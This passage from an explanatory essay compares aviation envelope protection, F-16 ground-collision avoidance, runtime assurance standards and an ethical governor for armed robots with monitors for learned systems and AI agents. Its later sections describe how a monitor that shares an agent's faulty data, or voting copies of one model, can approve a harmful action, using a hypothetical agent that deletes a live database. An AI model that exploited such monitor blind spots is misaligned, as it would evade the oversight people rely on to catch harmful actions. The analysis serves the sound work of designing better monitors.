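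Rober and colleagues also tried the neural-network filter on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to walk past two obstacles using only its own estimate of its position. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the team added a sideways error of 15 centimeters. The robot collided in 3 of 10 trials with the ordinary filter and in none with the new one. If the two filters were equally good, all three collisions would still happen with the ordinary one about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence by itself. The simulations are stronger evidence, but even 1,000 runs without a failure only show that the true failure rate is probably below 0.3% per run.

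The error stayed within the assumed bound in all of these tests. In the simulations, the team drew each error from within the bound it gave the filters, and on the robot it set the bound to cover both the drift and the added error. The results therefore show how well a filter uses a correct bound, but they don't cover a fault such as an unexpected 21° vane offset, which would exceed the bound.

### Keeping an escape available

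Many robust filters also lack an advance proof that a safe command will always exist, especially when the controls have limited power. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) proves that a safe command always exists under certain conditions. The designer has to supply a backup controller and a backup set, a usually small region where that controller can keep the system indefinitely despite errors in the estimate.

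During operation, the filter predicts where the backup controller would take the system over the next few seconds. Since the true starting point is uncertain, the filter surrounds the predicted path with a tube wide enough to contain the true one. The whole tube has to stay within the safe limits and end inside the backup set. As long as it does, the system can safely hand control to the backup controller.

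The width of the tube limits how far ahead the filter can look. In the general formula from van Wijk and colleagues, an initial error ε can grow after a time τ to

ε · e^(Lτ)

where L depends on how sensitive the system's motion is to its state and controls. With L = 0.5 per second, an error of 2° becomes more than 24° after five seconds, wider than the whole range of angles at which an airliner can fly. For some systems a designer can calculate a narrower tube, but the general formula may be too cautious to use.

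The closest equivalent in an airliner is the table of pitch and thrust settings for unreliable airspeed, which pilots can use without data from pitot probes or angle-of-attack vanes. This backup also works only from certain states. Air France 447 was in one of them when its autopilot disconnected, but not after the wing stalled.

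## Monitors for learned and autonomous systems: what the aviation cases do and do not show

A barrier-function guarantee requires a mathematical model of the vehicle. Engineers who want to fly a neural network or a cheap commercial autopilot often use a looser arrangement called runtime assurance. They leave the complicated controller unproven, and a monitor tracks what happens in operation and switches to a simple backup if something goes wrong. The aviation cases apply directly to this arrangement because its monitor also acts on a state estimate. They are less relevant to monitors that check whether a robot may fire on a target or whether a computer program is about to do harm.

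### A simple controller guarding a complex one

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 for upgrading control systems while they run. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace its path from there to an industry standard for drones, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021. The standard describes five parts:

- The complex function does the normal work. It may be a neural network or any other component that nobody can certify at reasonable cost.
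- The input manager checks incoming data before the other trusted parts use them.
- The safety monitor watches the complex function, the behavior of the whole aircraft, or both.
- The switch decides whose commands reach the aircraft.
- The recovery function is a simpler, trusted controller that keeps the aircraft safe.

The German Aerospace Center used this design in a study of low-altitude cargo drones. If the drone crosses a virtual fence, the system ends the flight so that the drone does not reach a populated area.

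Simplex replaces the complex controller's command with a backup controller's, whereas filters from control theory change the command as little as possible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, treats both as forms of runtime assurance. Switching is more abrupt than filtering, but the backup can be an old, well-understood design.

The trusted parts (the monitor, switch and backup) must meet the assurance level required for the task the complex function performs. If a failure of that task could destroy the aircraft, they need the highest level, but the neural network doesn't have to meet any. The designer can then update the network without recertifying everything.

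The standard also requires coverage, which means that at every speed, altitude or other condition in which the complex function operates, some monitor must be able to detect misbehavior and some recovery function must be able to handle it. Where either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid operation. In a worked example from an FAA software specialist, a conventional recovery function backs up a learning autopilot, and the pilot is a second backup. Air France 447 is a reason to apply the coverage test to the pilot too, because its copilots had never practiced manual flying at high altitude, where they had to take over when the autopilot disconnected.

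### What the monitor may trust

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) divides data into assured and unassured. The monitor may use unassured data only after the input manager has conditioned them, validated them and checked their consistency.

An item is "assured" when there is sufficient evidence that it was built with acceptable rigor. That evidence doesn't show whether its reading is correct at a given moment. The angle-of-attack vanes on the MAX and the Airbus aircraft were certified equipment, so they would presumably have counted as assured even while they were frozen, broken or off by 21°.

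The consistency check offers more protection. The standard defines dynamic consistency as a comparison of independently measured variables using known models of how they behave. A synthetic angle of attack is such a check, as is the A330's rule that airspeed cannot fall by 30 knots in a second. But according to Nagarajan and colleagues, the working group let designers decide how to implement the components. A designer could therefore build an input manager that only compares two vanes, which would miss the fault if water got into both.

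The 2017 edition also advised that repeated recoveries during one mission may indicate that the complex function is performing badly. That is a sensible first guess if the monitor's inputs are right, but on Lion Air 610, MCAS activated more than 20 times because its input was wrong. A log of interventions can't be used to distinguish a badly performing function from a faulty monitor input unless it also records evidence about the sensors.

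### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-known fielded system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, guards against a human pilot's failures. It takes over when the pilot is about to fly into the ground, for instance after passing out in a hard turn. The ASTM standard uses ground-collision avoidance as its first worked example, and its scope allows a person to fill the role of the complex function.

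Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the system predicts the aircraft's path from navigation data, a model of the aircraft's performance and a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g at the last instant. Each input can be wrong in its own way:

| Input | Example of an error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Position from GPS and inertial navigation | 100 meters off, over a 30° slope | Ground height wrong by about 190 feet |
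| Terrain map, loaded before takeoff | A ridge shown too low | Pull-up starts too late |
| Performance model | Aircraft turns less tightly than predicted | Pull-up needs more height than allowed |

Waiting until the last instant to intervene avoids needless interventions but leaves almost no time to check the data. An F-16 diving at 480 knots and 30° below the horizon loses about 400 feet every second, and a 5 g pull-up takes roughly 700 feet once the wings are level. A one-second wait to confirm a suspicious reading, similar to the wait the A330's computers used, would therefore add about 400 feet to the height needed. The designer would have to start every recovery that much earlier, and pilots who fly low on purpose would experience more false interventions.

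A source that needs no confirmation over time helps. An earlier test version also used a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly and can therefore reveal an error in the map or position.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that converging chevrons appear on the pilot's head-up display, with an audible alert, before the system acts. The pilot can disable the system or pull harder than it does. The first pilot it saved pulled 7 g and recovered at 1,680 feet above the ground. The automatic maneuver alone would have recovered about 1,300 feet lower, leaving a margin of under 400 feet, which a map or altitude error of the same size would have eliminated.

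Bad data would usually do less harm in the F-16's ground collision avoidance system than in stall protection. If the system fails to intervene, the pilot is in the same position as in an F-16 without it, because it replaced no older safeguard. A false activation pulls the aircraft away from the ground, though it could still surprise a pilot flying in formation. One of the design rules published by Air Combat Command is that the system should activate only when necessary to avoid a collision, which is a reason for it to stay passive when the data are in doubt.

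The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* (undated) credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. One of those pilots was unconscious, and *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes the recovery as the fourth confirmed save. The laboratory also says that flying into terrain accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98% of such accidents. If both figures hold, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of the deaths. These figures cover only successes, and a full account would also need the number of false pull-ups per flight hour.

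One advantage of Auto GCAS is that its information does not pass through the controller it monitors, the pilot. A pilot who loses consciousness or misjudges the height does not affect the GPS receiver or the map.

### The ethical governor

In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues designed an action filter for armed robots, which they called an ethical governor after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. It sits between the robot's controller and its weapons and blocks any use of force that would break the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement.

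The governor works in two stages. The first turns perception into logical statements, such as "the target is an enemy convoy" or "the target is near a hospital." The second applies two sets of rules to those statements. Prohibitions forbid an attack, for example on a cultural site. Obligations call for one, for example on enemy convoys in a designated zone. In simplified form, the governor permits an attack only if

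λ ≥ τ, no prohibition applies, and at least one obligation applies

where λ is the perception system's certainty about the target and τ is a threshold that people set before the mission. If an attack passes, the governor searches for a weapon and release position that limit the expected harm to civilians and buildings. If none is acceptable, it suppresses the attack.

The governor was tested on a simulated drone whose controller tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered in a cemetery. The governor identified the cemetery as a cultural site and blocked the attack. In another, a convoy was near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a position from which a bomb would damage neither building, and permitted the attack although it might kill the people in the taxi.

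Suppose the convoy consists of families fleeing the fighting, and the perception system labels it an enemy convoy with a certainty of 0.95, above the 0.9 threshold. Under that label, no prohibition applies, but an obligation does. The governor applies every rule correctly and permits an attack on civilians. This is a missed intervention, as at Perpignan. The search for the least harmful release position also fails, because it does not count the families in the vehicles as civilians.

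The design depends on perception, and Arkin's team called accurate identification of targets, with a measure of its uncertainty, a major assumption of the research. Their main provision for doubt is a certainty threshold below which the robot may not attack, though it may maneuver for a better view and draw on outside intelligence. When the governor blocks an attack, it informs the planning system and can advise the operator. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) adds an advisor for the people who authorize a mission and discusses what follows if an operator overrides the system. Arkin does not expect such robots to behave perfectly in battle, and compares them with human soldiers, who also misidentify targets.

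A threshold guards against doubt that the perception system reports, but not against confident mistakes, and even a carefully measured certainty figure can be wrong. Suppose a classifier recognizes 99% of military convoys and mistakes 1% of civilian convoys for military ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 99% of its "military" labels are right. Among 5,000 convoys in a region where only one in 50 is military, it would correctly label 99 of the 100 military convoys and mislabel 49 of the 4,900 civilian ones, so about a third of the convoys it calls military would be civilian. If the robot still reports a certainty of 0.99, raising the threshold τ from 0.9 to 0.95 changes nothing.

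Unlike an airliner, the robot has the option of doing nothing. If the governor issues no command, the drone continues its mission. Withholding fire can lead to deaths when the robot is protecting someone, but it usually leaves time for another look. That look needs to come from a different source, because a second image from the same camera, judged by the same classifier, may repeat the error, much as both electrical outputs of a frozen vane give the same wrong reading.

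### When the monitor shares the agent's perception

Runtime assurance is meant to contain whatever a learned component does. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) acknowledges that such a component may still behave unexpectedly, but says the architecture keeps this from affecting the system's safety. Whether the architecture succeeds depends on where the unexpected behavior arises.

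A learned controller can fail because it makes a bad decision, or because its decision is reasonable but based on a faulty perception of the situation. If a delivery robot detects a pedestrian but drives on, a monitor that uses the robot's own list of detected objects will stop it. If the vision system misses the pedestrian, the list won't include them, and the same monitor will let the robot continue. A monitor using a separate distance sensor could catch both errors, though some conditions, such as heavy rain, might impair both the sensor and the camera.

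A small share of common errors can cause more failures than all the independent ones, as with vanes that freeze together. If the controller proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 hours, and a tenth of these proposals come from a perception error that also affects the monitor, one dangerous action gets past the monitor every 10,000 hours, however good its rules are.

Monitors for software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, can also rely on the same faulty data as the system they check. For example, an agent may be assigned to clear a test database when someone has mistakenly labeled the live customer database "test". A second model that checks the agent's log for harmful actions finds a reasonable plan and a matching label, and approves the deletion. A more capable monitor may not help, because the log contains no sign of the error. Counting how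 many customers used the database in the last hour would reveal the error, because that number does not come from the label.

### European guidance on learned components

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for machine learning in aircraft. EASA (2026) sorts applications by the role of the human. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

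In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover Levels 1 and 2 and models trained by supervised or unsupervised learning, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add them to the rules for each part of aviation. A draft concept paper of June 2026 adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and Level 3 operations, in which, as EASA puts it, the human may be remote or not present at all. Comments on the draft closed in August.

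A developer has to define the learned component's operational design domain, the conditions in which it must work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that this domain also guides the choice of training data. A natural safeguard is to check in flight that the inputs stay inside the domain. Like the A330's plausibility limit, this check would catch a vane that reads 74.5° but not the frozen vanes at Perpignan. To catch those, the domain has to describe which values of variables such as angle, speed and weight can occur together, and the tests have to include faulty sensors that agree with each other.

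EASA's position is close to what the accidents suggest on two points. The agency warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and tells authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. It also says that a tool may not need its own qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output. The key condition is independence, which a monitor fed by the tool's own sensors would have difficulty meeting.

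### What writers on AI take from the accidents

Some sources treat MCAS as an early AI failure. The OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, classifies it as an AI system because it makes automated decisions from sensor data. The A320's 1988 protections would also qualify by that test. Tallam's *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) calls MCAS AI-driven and attributes to it "goal misgeneralization," the tendency of a trained system to pursue the wrong goal in new situations. But MCAS had no learned goal. It was a static, rule-based system, as the same paper also says, and it followed a bad specification using a false angle-of-attack reading. Tallam rightly criticizes the reliance on a single sensor, but is less convincing when he suggests that MCAS was brittle because it lacked adaptive learning,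 since a controller that had learned to trust the same sensor could have made the same mistake.

A second group draws a lesson about organizations. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies, like Boeing, largely define and conduct the safety checks on their own products. They describe four pressures that lead organizations to accept growing risks: competition, false confidence from past success, information that does not reach decision-makers, and weakening outside oversight.

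The MAX case supports much of this. Boeing followed FAA guidance when it assumed a three-second reaction, which fits the paper's point that a company can complete every safety process and still fail. But "normalization of deviance" means that people get used to a warning sign because nothing terrible follows, and MCAS had almost no such history before the first crash, apart from the previous evening's flight. The pitot probes of the A330 and A340 fit the concept much better, because Airbus knew of 16 incidents, all survived, and kept its "major" rating. Barkett and colleagues also write that the MAX pilots could not override MCAS, but the crew of Ethiopian 302 switched it off within 38 seconds and then could not trim the aircraft by hand.

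The paper uses these cases because investigators had documented them well, and it presents them as evidence of how drift works, not of how often it ends in disaster. That limits what anyone can predict from them about AI companies. The paper's proposal for an independent investigator modeled on the NTSB is better supported, since most of what the public knows about these accidents comes from flight recorders and investigators who did not work for the manufacturer.

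Air France 447 is usually cited as a warning about human backups. tianpan.co's *The Warm Standby Problem* (2026), a blog post about override buttons for AI, cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that reliable automation deprives people of the practice they need when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the same argument to people who supervise AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer." The copilots' lack of practice fits this argument. But the blog post overstates how long they had to recover from the developing stall. It gives them about four minutes, while by the BEA's account the aircraft was probably beyond recovery in less than two. Earlier crews had kept control after the same failure, so the accident shows that a human backup can fail but is a poor guide to how often it will.

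The University of York's *Accidental autonomy* says that pilots need knowledge and time to take over. The MAX crews had too little of both. *Flying Too High* (2024), an episode of the podcast Cautionary Tales, uses flight 447 to question whether "human or computer, which is better?" is the right thing to ask. Comparing that flight with Qantas 72 supports the doubt. On Qantas 72, the captain had the right speed and the computers had the wrong angle of attack, while on flight 447 the computers detected the bad airspeed and the pilots did not work it out.

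### A measured angle and a judged harm

The comparison with envelope protection is direct for a monitor on a learned autopilot or a drone, because that monitor also relies on fallible sensors to determine physical state. It is much looser for a monitor that judges intent or harm.

| | Stall protection | Monitor judging intent or harm |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs to know | A few measured quantities | What an action will lead to, or why the agent chose it |
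| Source of the limit | Flight tests | Written rules and examples, which people may read differently |
| Means of checking an input | Physical laws and other sensors | Other records, where they exist |
| Redundancy | Two or three sensors | Often a single log or camera feed |
| How errors come to light | Flight recorders | Complaints, audits, sometimes nothing |

The largest difference is that a monitor screening requests to a learned system has no physical limit to check them against. The A330's airspeed check relied on a limit to how fast an airliner can slow down. A request for a building's floor plan can come from a burglar or from someone with a harmless purpose, in the same words, so a monitor with perfect data may still be unable to distinguish the two.

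Such a monitor can also misjudge a record that is complete and accurate. The aviation cases are little help here, because in nearly all of them the limit was reasonable and the measurement was false. Someone who takes them as a model may spend too much effort on the monitor's inputs and too little on whether it judges them correctly.

Redundancy carries over only partly to learned monitors. A company can run three monitors and let them vote, but three copies of one model reading the same log can all fail for the same reason, like three vanes sprayed with the same hose. Models from different developers may differ more, but if they learned from similar text, they may miss the same problems. Nobody can assume that their errors are independent without measuring how often they are wrong on the same cases.

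In other respects, the software monitor has the easier task. Its developers can test it on millions of stored cases in a day, including cases with planted errors, whereas Airbus and Boeing had to wait years for rare faults to appear in service. Many actions can also be delayed. If a monitor holds a payment or a deletion for a minute, there is time to query a second source or ask a person to review it. A monitor on a car at highway speed can't wait that long, so its designers must choose, as airliner designers do, whether it should act on doubtful data or disengage.
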